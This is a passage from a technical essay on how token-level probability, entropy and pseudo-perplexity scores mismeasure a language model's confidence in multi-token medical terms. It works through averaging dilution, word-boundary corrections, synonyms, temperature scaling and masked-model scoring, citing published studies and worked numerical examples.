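Measurements on generated text support this. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the Qwen3-8B model answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the most likely token had a probability above 0.998. Only 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were often word endings or parts of computer code or mathematical expressions. Those with the highest included "however", "suppose" and "since", which can change the direction of an argument. *HTPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in another million tokens, from answers to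 500 questions, where the most predictable tokens again included those that finish a word.

Wang and colleagues also varied how randomly the model chose its tokens. More randomness at the low-entropy tokens could make it write nonsense, while the same change at the high-entropy tokens gave much better results. This fits the idea that low-entropy tokens follow from choices the model has already made. Both studies analysed reasoning text and didn't single out medical terms, so they show that word endings are often easy to predict, but not how easy the endings of drug and disease names are.

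High probabilities for a term's later tokens can help tell a real name from an invented one, but they help little in choosing between two real diseases. If "olin" is nearly certain after "Antich", the word appeared in the model's training data. An invented name might have several improbable tokens, which would lower the average. But the correct diagnosis and most plausible wrong ones are all real words with familiar spellings, so their later tokens are all likely to have high probabilities.

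### A term inside a full sentence

In the earlier 20-token example, the surrounding sentence raised the score of a doubtful diagnosis. The next table extends that example to a longer answer, again with a probability of 0.98 for every token outside the term. It compares the original term, whose opening has a probability of 0.20, with the same term when the model is certain of the opening.

| Tokens in the answer | Mean, opening at 0.20 | Mean, opening at 1 | Length-normalised, opening at 0.20 | Length-normalised, opening at 1 |
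|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the term only) | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.698 | 0.963 |
| 20 | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.979 |

When the term stands alone, the doubtful opening lowers the mean by 0.16. In a 20-token answer it lowers the mean by 0.04, and in a 100-token answer by only 0.008. Small differences in phrasing can easily outweigh effects this small. If the other fifteen tokens in the 20-token answer had probabilities of 0.93 instead of 0.98, the mean would fall by almost 0.04, even though the probabilities of the five tokens in the diagnosis had not changed. In the 100-token answer, a change of less than 0.01 in the other tokens' average would be enough. The length-normalised probability keeps more of the difference made by the doubtful opening, but that difference still shrinks from 0.265 for the term alone to 0.016 for 100 tokens.

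*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of perplexity, that many high-probability tokens can hide a short factual error. It compares perplexity with the lowest token probability, which those tokens can't raise. With Llama-2-7B, the AUROC on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, was 0.388 for perplexity and 0.752 for the lowest token probability. Across four models and four sets of questions, the lowest token probability did better in 14 of 16 combinations. Both exceptions involved TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

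Perplexity's AUROC of 0.388 means that wrong answers usually looked more confident than right ones. Dilution alone doesn't explain this, because if easy text weakened the useful signal equally in all answers, the AUROC would move towards 0.5. Wrong answers could have looked more confident because they contained more easy text, or because of other differences between the answers. The comparison gives good reason to distrust averages over whole answers, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from dilution.

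Scoring each word separately excludes the surrounding sentence from the average, but a word's later tokens can still raise its score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that colour uncertain words red so that users know what to check. When the tokenizer splits a word such as "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty", the software averages the three log probabilities, converts the result to a geometric mean, and subtracts that from 1 to get the word's uncertainty. If the first token has a probability of 0.20 and the other two are certain, the word's uncertainty is 0.42. A one-token word with a probability of 0.20 would get 0.80 and be coloured a much darker red. Users can set a threshold for highlighting, and at 0.5 only the one-token word would be highlighted.

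Qiao and colleagues' own method, which finds the pair of neighbouring words with the lowest confidence, also averages over the tokens inside each word, so it would give the same three-token word a confidence of 0.73.

### Does one rare word lower the average?

Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, warn of the opposite problem: a single improbable word can greatly reduce an answer's length-normalised probability, even if the tokens after it are easy to predict. They work on a system at the American bank Capital One that answers questions from customer-support staff and withholds answers with low confidence. Such a system might withhold a correct answer because it contains an improbable word.

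In a 20-token answer where every token has a probability of 0.98, changing one token's probability to 0.001 lowers the length-normalised probability (the geometric mean) from 0.98 to 0.69. The arithmetic mean falls only to 0.93, so a single low-probability token mainly affects the geometric mean.

An answer's average score can be too high compared with the probability of the diagnosis and still be lower than it would have been without the doubtful word. In the 20-token example with the five-token diagnosis, the mean is 0.936, which is far above the diagnosis's own probability of 0.166 but below the 0.98 of the surrounding text.

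A term raises an answer's average only if the term's own average is higher than that of the other tokens. Consider again a term with an opening at 0.20 and certain tokens after it. If the other tokens have an average of b, the term raises the mean token probability when it has more than 0.80/(1 − b) tokens. For the length-normalised probability, it needs more than log 0.20 / log b. In whole tokens, this gives:

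| Average of the other tokens (b) | Tokens the term needs to raise the mean | Tokens the term needs to raise the length-normalised probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.98 | 41 | 80 |

Most tokens in a fluent sentence have probabilities close to 1, so a doubtful medical term nearly always lowers the average. It can raise the average if the rest of the text is even less predictable, perhaps because the model could have phrased the explanation in many ways.

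A low-probability term lowers an answer's average score less when the tokenizer splits it into several tokens. Suppose an answer contains a diagnosis with probability 0.20 and fifteen other tokens with probability 0.98 each. If the diagnosis is a single token, the answer's mean token probability is 0.931 and its length-normalised probability is 0.887. If the diagnosis is split into five tokens and the last four each have probability 1, the scores rise to 0.945 and 0.909, even though the probability of the diagnosis is still 0.20.

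This effect depends on how well the model can predict the term's spelling. Every token in a new drug's name may be hard to predict. A five-token name with token probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70 would have a mean of 0.48 and a length-normalised probability of 0.44. Its low score would stand out even if the name was correct, the kind of false alarm that concerns Huang and colleagues. A familiar name for the wrong disease creates the opposite risk of a missed error, because its predictable later tokens hide the low probability at the beginning.

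Repetition also weakens the effect of a rare term. *ChemAU* (Liu, Ma et al., 2025) describes a model that had to calculate the number of moles in 80 grams of "Yellow Prussiate of Potash", an old name for potassium ferrocyanide. The model mistook it for potassium ferricyanide, a different compound, and repeated that name in all three steps of its reasoning, with scores of 0.72, 0.81 and 1.0 in turn. The paper calls these scores "logits", which usually means the raw values a model converts into probabilities, but treats them as a measure of how strongly the model expects the term.

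They report that the values for chemical terms typically start low and rise as the reasoning continues, probably because the model comes to treat the terms as part of the topic. Repeating the wrong compound did not make it more correct, but its average over the three mentions is 0.84. The more often an answer repeats a wrong term, the less the low value at the first mention affects the average.

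## Why the probability of the whole term is not enough either

The whole-term probability avoids the dilution that averaging causes, but it is only the chance that the model writes one string of tokens. A clinician wants to know the probability the model assigns to the disease. These probabilities can differ because the disease has other names, the string is also the beginning of a longer name, or extra wording makes the string longer.

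For technical terms, synonyms and unscored endings are probably the most serious of these problems, because either can change which diagnosis scores highest. Alternative ways of splitting the same word into tokens usually matter least. This ranking is based on arithmetic and separate experiments, most of them outside medicine.

### Terms that begin alike

One tempting shortcut is to score only the first token, which is often where the model makes its choice. The trouble is that many names start with "Ant". Suppose a model has to explain why a patient is confused. It gives "Ant" a probability of 0.60 and "Ser", which begins "serotonin syndrome", the other 0.40. The tokenizer starts three of the possible answers with "Ant":

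| Diagnosis | First token | Whole-term probability |
|---|---|---|
| Serotonin syndrome | Ser | 0.40 |
| Anticholinergic toxicity | Ant | 0.25 |
| Antidepressant overdose | Ant | 0.20 |
| Antifreeze poisoning | Ant | 0.15 |

A first-token score would give anticholinergic toxicity 0.60, more than twice its probability, because three diagnoses start with "Ant". The first token's probability is only an upper bound on the probability of the whole term. Software that always picks the most probable token would also start with "Ant" and miss serotonin syndrome, the most likely single diagnosis. Multiplying the probabilities of all the term's tokens handles shared beginnings correctly, because the product includes the probability of the later choice among the three "Ant" diagnoses.

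Entropy has the same problem in reverse. The entropy at the first token is 0.67, but the entropy over the four diagnoses is 1.32. The difference of 0.65 is the entropy remaining after "Ant" (1.08) multiplied by the probability of "Ant" (0.60). First-token entropy is therefore a lower bound on the entropy of the whole word or term.

Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) measured this gap in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, a paper for researchers who use language models to predict reading speed. At each point in a text, they sampled 512 complete next words from GPT-2 small and averaged the words' negative log probabilities. This estimate of word entropy was consistently higher than first-token entropy. The relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because more nouns and adjectives have several tokens.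 First-token entropy is therefore too low overall and also distorts comparisons between words.

Medical terms consist mostly of nouns and adjectives, so they are likely to have the larger gap, although Clark and colleagues used ordinary texts and an old model. They suggest that a larger vocabulary may reduce the distortion. Their method stops at the end of a word, so it would count the uncertainty about "Anticholinergic" but not the uncertainty about whether "toxicity" or "syndrome" follows.

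### Where a term ends

Suppose a model has to explain a patient's dangerously low blood sugar. It gives the token "insulin" a probability of 0.70, and after "insulin" it gives "oma" 0.60. The answer "insulin" would mean the patient had injected too much of it, while an insulinoma is a tumour that produces it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.70 for "insulin" and 0.42 for "insulinoma". These add up to 1.12, but the probabilities of two answers that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1.

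The error occurs because most tokenizers attach a space to the front of the next word's first token, so no token marks the end of "insulin". The 0.70 is therefore the combined probability of all words that begin with "insulin", including "insulinoma". Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1. In their example, "matron" consists of "mat" and "ron", so it can never score higher than "mat", even in a sentence where "mat" makes no sense.

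They correct the product as follows:

word probability = product of the token probabilities × (B after the word) / (B before the word)

B is the total probability of all tokens that begin a new word. Pimentel and Meister independently derived the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024), and they also count the end of the text as a boundary. In the example, B is 0.40 after "insulin". If B is 1 before "insulin" and 1 after "insulinoma", the corrected probabilities are 0.28 for "insulin" and 0.42 for "insulinoma", so the correction reverses their order.

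The calculation can be done without running the model again, but it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which commercial interfaces don't return. For a name of several words, the corrections between the words cancel, leaving one factor at the start of the name and one at the end.

The effect has been modest so far. Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier studies of reading times and word lengths with corrected probabilities. The measurements changed by small but statistically significant amounts, and the earlier conclusions held. Their corrected values predicted reading times slightly better. Oh and Schuler found a worse fit and attribute the discrepancy to different statistical models. They limit their claims to models of human reading and exclude question answering. The arithmetic applies to any word probability, but the correction is large only when the word could plausibly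 continue into a longer one, as "insulin" could.

A correction at the end of a word can't separate "diabetes" from "diabetes insipidus", a rare disorder of water balance unrelated to blood sugar. A space follows "diabetes" in the longer name too, so the score has to include the probability of the token that ends the whole answer. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) shows this with a question about the location of the Sistine Chapel. The model gives "vatican" a probability of 0.80, then either ends the answer (0.60) or adds "city" (0.40). Once the score includes the ending token, "vatican" has a probability of 0.48 and "vatican city" 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for all other answers.

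With the same numbers, "diabetes" would drop from 0.80 to 0.48 and "diabetes insipidus" would have 0.32. The correction is essential here because the two names refer to different diseases. For the Vatican, it moves the score away from what a user wants to know, which is the total probability of 0.80, because both answers are right. Deciding whether a longer name is a synonym or a different disease requires medical knowledge that token probabilities don't provide.

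Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues also tested the idea on 500 general-knowledge questions. They sampled several answers to each and used the probability left over for unseen answers as a measure of uncertainty. When they included the end token's probability, this measure did about as well as entropy over sampled answers, even with a single sample. A version without the end token did worst, and its AUROC fell sharply as they added samples. But that version also normalised for length, so the test doesn't show how much of its poor performance came from the missing end token.

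A diagnosis in the middle of a sentence has no end token after it. "Diabetes" might be followed by a comma, "is", or "insipidus", so software would have to identify which continuations extend the name.

### Several names for one diagnosis

A heart attack and a myocardial infarction are the same event, but to a language model they are different strings. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the cause of a patient's chest pain:

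| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.40 |
| Heart attack | 0.30 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The model gives a heart attack a probability of 0.55, split between the names "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". That makes it a more likely diagnosis than pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, even though "pulmonary embolism" is the most probable single name. If the model wrote "myocardial infarction", the whole-term probability would be less than half of the 0.55 for the disease.

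Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). One of their questions asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on it. Differences in capitalisation can also divide the probability, as can British and American spellings such as "anaemia" and "anemia". Diseases with a single common name, such as cholera, therefore have an advantage over those with many.

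Medicine has unusually many synonyms. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) notes that doctors may write hypertension as "high blood pressure", "elevated blood pressure", "htn" or "hbp". The UMLS, a large medical thesaurus, lists 3.2 million English concepts with the phrases that express them.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of whether models change a diagnosis to match a patient's beliefs, found that recent models also rarely word a diagnosis the same way twice. The study used the UMLS, a medical thesaurus, to decide whether two names meant the same disease. On medical exam questions, this settled 81 to 92 percent of the comparisons between a model's first diagnosis and a later one, except for GPT-5.6 Luna, where it settled 71 percent. Long, specific names were often missing. The thesaurus had no entry for "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due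 to Fusobacterium species", so simple text matching would treat "Fusobacterium pyogenic hepatic abscesses" as a different diagnosis. Adding up the probabilities of all the names a thesaurus lists would therefore miss some of the longest terms.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of synonyms. It divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is":

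score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase)

A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2 percent with plain probabilities to 58.0 percent. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 percent.

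The division also cancels how common a disease is, which matters in diagnosis. Suppose a model gives influenza a probability of 0.30 after reading a case and 0.03 after only the words "the diagnosis is", while typhoid gets 0.003 and 0.0002. The corrected scores are 10 for influenza and 15 for typhoid, although the model gives influenza a hundred times the probability of typhoid after reading the case. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this division gives artificially low scores to answers that fit many different questions. The scores can also exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities.

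Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when synonyms can change a multiple-choice answer. If the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, even giving all of it to the second option can't put that option first. Suppose a test lists only "pulmonary embolism" and "myocardial infarction", with the probabilities in the table. The gap is 0.15 and the unlisted probability is 0.35, so synonyms could change the answer. When the researchers showed instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5 percent of answers. In that setting, Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered accuracy.

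An open-ended diagnosis has no list of options to show the model, but the prompt can still ask for a consistent format. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) takes this approach to variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS". Asking for the formal medical name might similarly concentrate the probability on "myocardial infarction", but it wouldn't help with diseases that have several formal names. The more general solution is to group answers by meaning before adding up their probabilities.

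### Longer names and longer answers

The product of the token probabilities falls with every token that isn't certain, but tokens that complete a predictable spelling lower it only slightly. If the first token of a diagnosis has a probability of 0.20 and each later token has 0.98, the whole-term probability is 0.18 for a five-token name and 0.17 for a nine-token name.

Extra detail lowers the probability much more. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that a patient has pneumonia and, if so, gives the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* a 50 percent chance of being the cause. The specific diagnosis then has a probability of 0.45. This drop is correct because a more specific claim is less likely to be true. But if the model is equally likely to write "due to" or "caused by" before the name of the bacterium, the probability of each wording is only 0.225, even though both make the same claim.

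In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues measured how length affects confidence scores for outputs longer than a single term. They took samples of 2,000 items from sets of translations, summaries and school mathematics problems, and fitted a straight line to each confidence score against output length. With Llama 3.1 8B, the product of the token probabilities gave longer outputs lower confidence. Perplexity and mean token entropy generally gave them higher confidence, even though dividing by length should have removed the effect. Both trends were misleading for translations, whose quality barely depended on length. In mathematics, longer answers were wrong more often, so some loss of confidence was justified.

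Vashurin and colleagues propose subtracting from each output's score the confidence that the fitted line predicts for an output of that length. Where length is related to quality, they use answers of known quality to estimate that relationship and add it back. To do this for diagnoses, a hospital would need graded cases, because long names may belong to rare diseases that the model gets wrong more often.

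The grading method can hide the length penalty or make it look useful. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of deciding whether an answer was right. Some automatic graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and these tended to mark long answers wrong. The product also gives long answers low confidence, so it seemed to detect errors better than it did. Answer length alone was a competitive score under these graders but ranked last under language-model judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues also used language models as judges, yet length was often among their best scores, so how well length works seems to depend on the questions as well as the grader.

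For a diagnosis only a few tokens long, the product of the token probabilities is usually the better starting point. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends plain probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers. In its tests on short answers about images, normalising made only small and inconsistent differences. The normalised version did best in a test where the responses averaged 1,740 tokens.

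### Temperature scaling

Models are often overconfident, and a common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw values behind the probabilities by a number T. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Temperature scaling keeps the ranking of tokens at any one step but can change the ranking of whole terms.

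Suppose a model gives "nephropathy" a probability of 0.19 and a one-token rival 0.80. The tokenizer splits "nephropathy" into "neph", with a probability of 0.20, and "ropathy", with 0.95. Fifty unlikely continuations share the remaining 0.05 equally at the second step. At temperature T = 2, "neph" rises to 0.33, but "ropathy" falls to 0.38 because the unlikely continuations all gain probability. The whole-term probability drops from 0.19 to 0.13.

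If "nephropathy" were a single token, the first step would assign probabilities of 0.19 to "nephropathy", 0.01 to the fragment "neph" and 0.80 to the rival. The same temperature would raise the probability of "nephropathy" to 0.30. The tokenizer therefore determines whether scaling raises or lowers the model's apparent confidence in the diagnosis.

*Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* explains how words can move in opposite directions like this, but its measurements suggest that most words move in the same direction. With GPT-2 small at a temperature of about 2.5, 98.1 percent of multi-token words and 93.0 percent of single-token words in one collection of texts lost probability. In another collection, the figures were 93.0 and 92.1 percent. So the more common problem is probably that multi-token words lose too much probability.

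Calibration showed the same pattern. In the first collection, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.9 percentage points for tokens in split words and 1.7 for single-token words before scaling, and 43 and 29 points after it. The researchers had chosen the temperature to match human reading times, and one chosen for calibration would increase the gaps less. Calibrating the finished score for a diagnosis, instead of adjusting each token, avoids the problem. It also leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, as long as higher scores stay higher.

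### Other ways to split the same word

A model can spell the same word with different tokens. The toy vocabulary from the first section splits "migraine" into m, i, g, rain, e. But it also contains "ain", "ai" and the single letters, so the model could also write "rain" as r + ain, r + ai + n, or r + a + i + n. The full probability of "migraine" is the sum of the probabilities of all four versions, but the product of token probabilities normally covers only the tokenizer's default version. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the probabilities of the default versions of all possible strings can therefore add up to less than 1.

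A long text can be split into tokens in too many ways to check one by one. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that calculating the exact sum of their probabilities is #P-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Its sampling estimates suggest that the default split has nearly all the probability in most cases.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues reached a similar result in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), using GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. Including other splits usually improved the log probability of a text by less than 0.5 percent, though the improvement was 1 to 2 percent for some material, such as tweets and transcribed speeches. A 2 percent improvement in log probability would raise a term's probability from 0.166 to only 0.172.

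These averages cover mostly common words, and rare ones can behave differently. Chirkova and colleagues estimated that in Wikipedia text the default split had more than 99.9 percent of the probability for 90 percent of words, but less than half for 0.7 percent, including "temnospondyls" (a group of extinct amphibians) and "brevirostrine" (short-snouted). For these words, the product would be less than half the word's true probability. Some rare disease names may belong to this group, but the estimate comes from the small GPT-2 model, and newer models may have learned the default splits better.

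The probability assigned to non-default token splits may also contain useful information. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites an experiment in which using these splits gave better question-answering results than ordinary decoding. For most diagnoses, though, far less probability is lost to other splits of the same name than to other names for the diagnosis.

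## Measurements on multi-token words and cardiology text

Averaging raises the score of a multi-token term as a matter of arithmetic, but only experiments can show how predictable the tokens of real words are. These experiments have to separate the effects of splitting and rarity, because tokenizers split rare words more often and models also know less about them. The closest attempts use masked models, which fill gaps in a finished text instead of writing a new one. Researchers can use them to score the same word twice, once with its other tokens visible and once with some of them hidden, and leave everything else unchanged.

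### How a masked model scores text

BERT and RoBERTa are the best-known masked language models. Masked models are trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. They are small by current standards, so a hospital can run them on ordinary hardware to find mentions of diseases and drugs in patient records.

A masked model has no left-to-right probabilities to multiply, so scoring a text needs another procedure. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, hide one token, record the probability the model gives it, put it back, and go on to the next. Their pseudo-perplexity turns the results into a single number, as perplexity does for a generative model:

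pseudo-perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all the other tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and lower values again mean more predictable text.

Their example of the name "San Francisco" shows how much a token's probability can depend on the text after it. GPT-2, which reads from left to right, gives "San" a probability of 0.0004 and "Francisco" 0.39. The masked model RoBERTa, which uses context from both sides, gives "San" 0.994 and "Francisco" 0.37. Both models use "San" to predict "Francisco", so those probabilities are close. RoBERTa's probability for "San" is more than 2,000 times higher than GPT-2's because only RoBERTa uses the "Francisco" that follows.

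Salazar and colleagues count this as an advantage for choosing between candidate transcripts of a recording, where a transcript shouldn't rank lower merely because it contains a rare name. Re-ranking with RoBERTa cut a speech recogniser's word errors by 30 percent on clean recordings. The same property is a fault when judging how strongly a text points to a particular word, because "Francisco" would make "San" nearly certain even in a sentence about Chicago.

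### Hiding the rest of the word

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found the same fault inside single words. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each token is easy to predict when the other two are visible, whatever the sentence is about, so the whole word gets a high score even where it is a surprising choice.

They compared three ways of scoring a word:

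- **Token masking**, the original method, hides only the token that the model has to predict.
- **Word-aware masking** also hides the later tokens of the same word, so the model sees the earlier ones, as a generative model would.
- **Whole-word masking** hides every token of the word each time.

All three leave the sentence's other words visible. The next table shows how they apply to "nephropathy", using the Jina tokenizer's four tokens and invented probabilities.

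| Method | ne | ph | rop | athy | Product | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Word-aware masking | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.68 |
| Whole-word masking | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 4.08 |

Token masking gives every token a high probability, including those where the model would otherwise have to choose between diseases. Word-aware masking lowers the probabilities of "ne" and "ph" but leaves those of "rop" and "athy" high. Its pseudo-perplexity of 1.68 corresponds to a length-normalised probability of 0.60, far above the product of the token probabilities, 0.13. This gap is the dilution that affects generated answers. Token masking raises the length-normalised probability from 0.60 to 0.98 because the model can see later tokens, which a generative model can't do. Whole-word masking makes the probability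 too low because the model has to predict "athy" without seeing how the word begins.

Kauf and Ivanova added up the log probabilities without dividing by length, so averaging did not dilute their results. They tested the methods on 782 pairs of simple sentences, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", and chose this collection because BERT's tokenizer splits nearly 20 percent of the words in it.

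Sentences with more tokens should on average be less probable, but with token masking they tended to score as more probable. All the sentences had between five and seven words, so much of the variation in token count must have come from split words. With both of the other methods, and with GPT-2's ordinary left-to-right scoring, sentences with more tokens tended to score as less probable, as expected.

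Common words should also score higher than rare ones when the context favours neither. To test this, the researchers put each word after "My word is" and compared its score with its frequency in Google's collection of scanned books. Token masking greatly overestimated rare words. Word-aware masking scores correlated much more strongly with frequency. The correlation was somewhat weaker for whole-word masking, apparently because that method penalises split words too heavily.

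The last expectation was that a masked model and a generative model should roughly agree about which sentences are probable. The correlation between BERT's and GPT-2's scores was very low with token masking and much higher with the other two methods. Word-aware masking gave a slightly higher correlation than the third method.

Rarity can't explain these differences, because the model, the words and the tokenizer stayed the same and only the hidden tokens changed. Consistent with this, the effects were weaker in the Brown corpus of American English and in LibriSpeech, a set of read-aloud books, where BERT's tokenizer splits only 8 percent of the words.

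Better scoring made much less difference when models had to choose between two closely matched sentences. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that usually differ by a single word. With word-aware masking, four masked models ranked between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points more of the pairs correctly. The smaller version of RoBERTa gained the most, rising from 85.4 to 86.7 percent. Inflation that affects both sentences equally cancels out when the two scores are compared. Two competing diagnoses usually share fewer tokens than a BLiMP pair, so the inflation is less likely to cancel.

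Word-aware masking still reveals to the model how many tokens the hidden word has. Three masked positions in a row, for example, rule out every one-token alternative. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge this, and also note that synonyms affect their scores and that languages with many tokens per word may behave differently from English.

### Cardiology documents in seven languages

The sentences about travellers and souvenirs contain few technical terms. Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest medical counterpart in *CardioLM*, although they mainly tested whether extra training on cardiology texts improves masked models. They scored 94 fictional patient cases. A clinician wrote each case in Czech, Dutch, English, Italian, Romanian, Spanish or Swedish, and professional translators produced the other six versions, making 658 documents.

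The researchers calculated pseudo-perplexity with token masking, using their own program, and with word-aware masking, using the public software library minicons. They applied both methods to whole documents and to medical spans alone, which are the words or phrases that name a disease, symptom, procedure or medication. One reason they give for using word-aware masking is that medical words get split into fragments. If only one fragment is masked, the visible ones make it easier to predict, so the perplexity is artificially low.

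These are the medians across documents for the models before the extra cardiology training:

| Model | Whole documents, word-aware | Whole documents, token | Medical spans, word-aware | Medical spans, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 56.49 | 22.68 | 38.88 | 4.90 |
| Dutch, general | 12.70 | 6.40 | 55.4 | 9.8 |
| Dutch, medical | 44.70 | 30.70 | 65.2 | 24.9 |
| English | 29.76 | 16.13 | 12.77 | 2.43 |
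| Italian | 11.15 | 4.87 | 15.52 | 2.51 |
| Romanian | 15.41 | 5.42 | 40.11 | 4.55 |
| Spanish | 27.92 | 33.72 | 14.16 | 6.72 |
| Swedish | 49.20 | 31.30 | 209.2 | 101 |

For the English model, word-aware masking gives a pseudo-perplexity 1.8 times as high as token masking on whole documents and 5.3 times as high on medical spans. The length-normalised probability for medical spans is 0.08 with word-aware masking and 0.41 with token masking. A reader who saw only the 0.41 would think the model predicts medical vocabulary fairly well.

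The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. With word-aware masking, medical spans are much harder for the Romanian model than whole documents (40.11 against 15.41). With token masking, they seem slightly easier (4.55 against 5.42). The same reversal occurs in the Italian model and the medical Dutch model. If the models with extra cardiology training are counted, it occurs in 8 of 15.

However, the reversals depend on using medians. Danu and colleagues also report geometric means, which give more weight to documents with very high values. By that measure, only 2 of the 15 models show a reversal, and medical spans are harder for the Romanian and Italian models with either method. The widening of the gap is more robust, since the ratio between the two methods is larger on medical spans than on whole documents for all 15 models with either average.

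Word splitting is the natural explanation. Word-aware and token masking hide the same thing when a word is a single token, so in principle only split words can make their results differ. A larger gap on medical spans means that more of their tokens belong to split words, that the fragments of medical words reveal more about one another, or both. The results pool spans of every length, so they don't show whether the gap grows with each additional token.

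### What else could widen the gap

The two programs differ in more than their masking. Different people wrote them, and because long documents don't fit into these models at once, each program scores overlapping sections and combines the results. The Spanish figures suggest that such details affect the scores. Hiding more of a word should normally make its tokens harder to predict and so raise pseudo-perplexity, but on whole Spanish documents word-aware masking lowers it (27.92 against 33.72). The Spanish model with extra cardiology training shows the same anomaly.

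Comparing medical spans with whole documents removes part of this problem. If the programs differ by a constant factor within each language, that factor affects both ratios equally and cancels. The gap on medical spans is 2.8 times the gap on whole documents in English and 2.5 times in Spanish, so Spanish fits the general pattern after all. Across the 15 models, this figure ranges from 1.3 to 3.2 in medians and from 1.3 to 2.2 in geometric means. But the difference between the programs may not be constant, and using a single program for both kinds of masking would have avoided the problem.

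Errors in finding the medical spans add further uncertainty. The fictional cases had no annotations, so Danu and colleagues used one of their own models to locate the terms. On a separate set of annotated case reports, 72 percent of the spans it marked were exactly right and 89 percent at least overlapped a correct one. The results leave out the terms it missed, which may well include the most unusual names.

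Word-aware masking is also limited to one word at a time. In "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", it hides the later pieces of "obstructive" but leaves "chronic" and "pulmonary disease" visible, and these nearly determine the missing word. For names of several words, even the higher of the two pseudo-perplexities is therefore probably too low. If a diagnosis appears several times in a document, the model can also predict it from the other mentions. This may partly explain why the English model assigns lower pseudo-perplexity to medical spans than to the surrounding text with both methods.

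The size of the gap depends on the model as well as its tokenizer. In English, extra cardiology training, which leaves the vocabulary unchanged, reduced the ratio on medical spans from 5.3 to 2.8, presumably because the model became better at inferring a term from the surrounding text and relied less on the term's fragments. In Swedish, the ratio rose from 2.1 to 6.1. The original Swedish model had a pseudo-perplexity of 101 even with the rest of each word visible, so it may have had to learn the spellings before the fragments could improve its predictions.

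Danu and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute values across languages or tokenizers, because word-aware masking reduces but doesn't eliminate the effect of splitting words into tokens. Salazar and colleagues gave a similar warning about pseudo-perplexity in general and suggested dividing by the number of words instead of tokens to lessen the problem. The values of 209.2 for Swedish and 12.77 for English therefore don't show that one model knows sixteen times as much cardiology as the other.

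Lower pseudo-perplexity also doesn't guarantee better performance on a task. The cardiology training reduced pseudo-perplexity by up to a factor of eight, but it changed the models' accuracy at finding medical terms by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Can Perplexity Predict Fine-tuning Performance?* (2024) describes a similar mismatch for Nepali. Models with byte-pair or morpheme-based tokenizers had much lower perplexity than the others, but a model with a SentencePiece tokenizer did best after training on language-understanding tasks. Neither comparison tested whether a score could be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

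### Evidence from models that write from left to right

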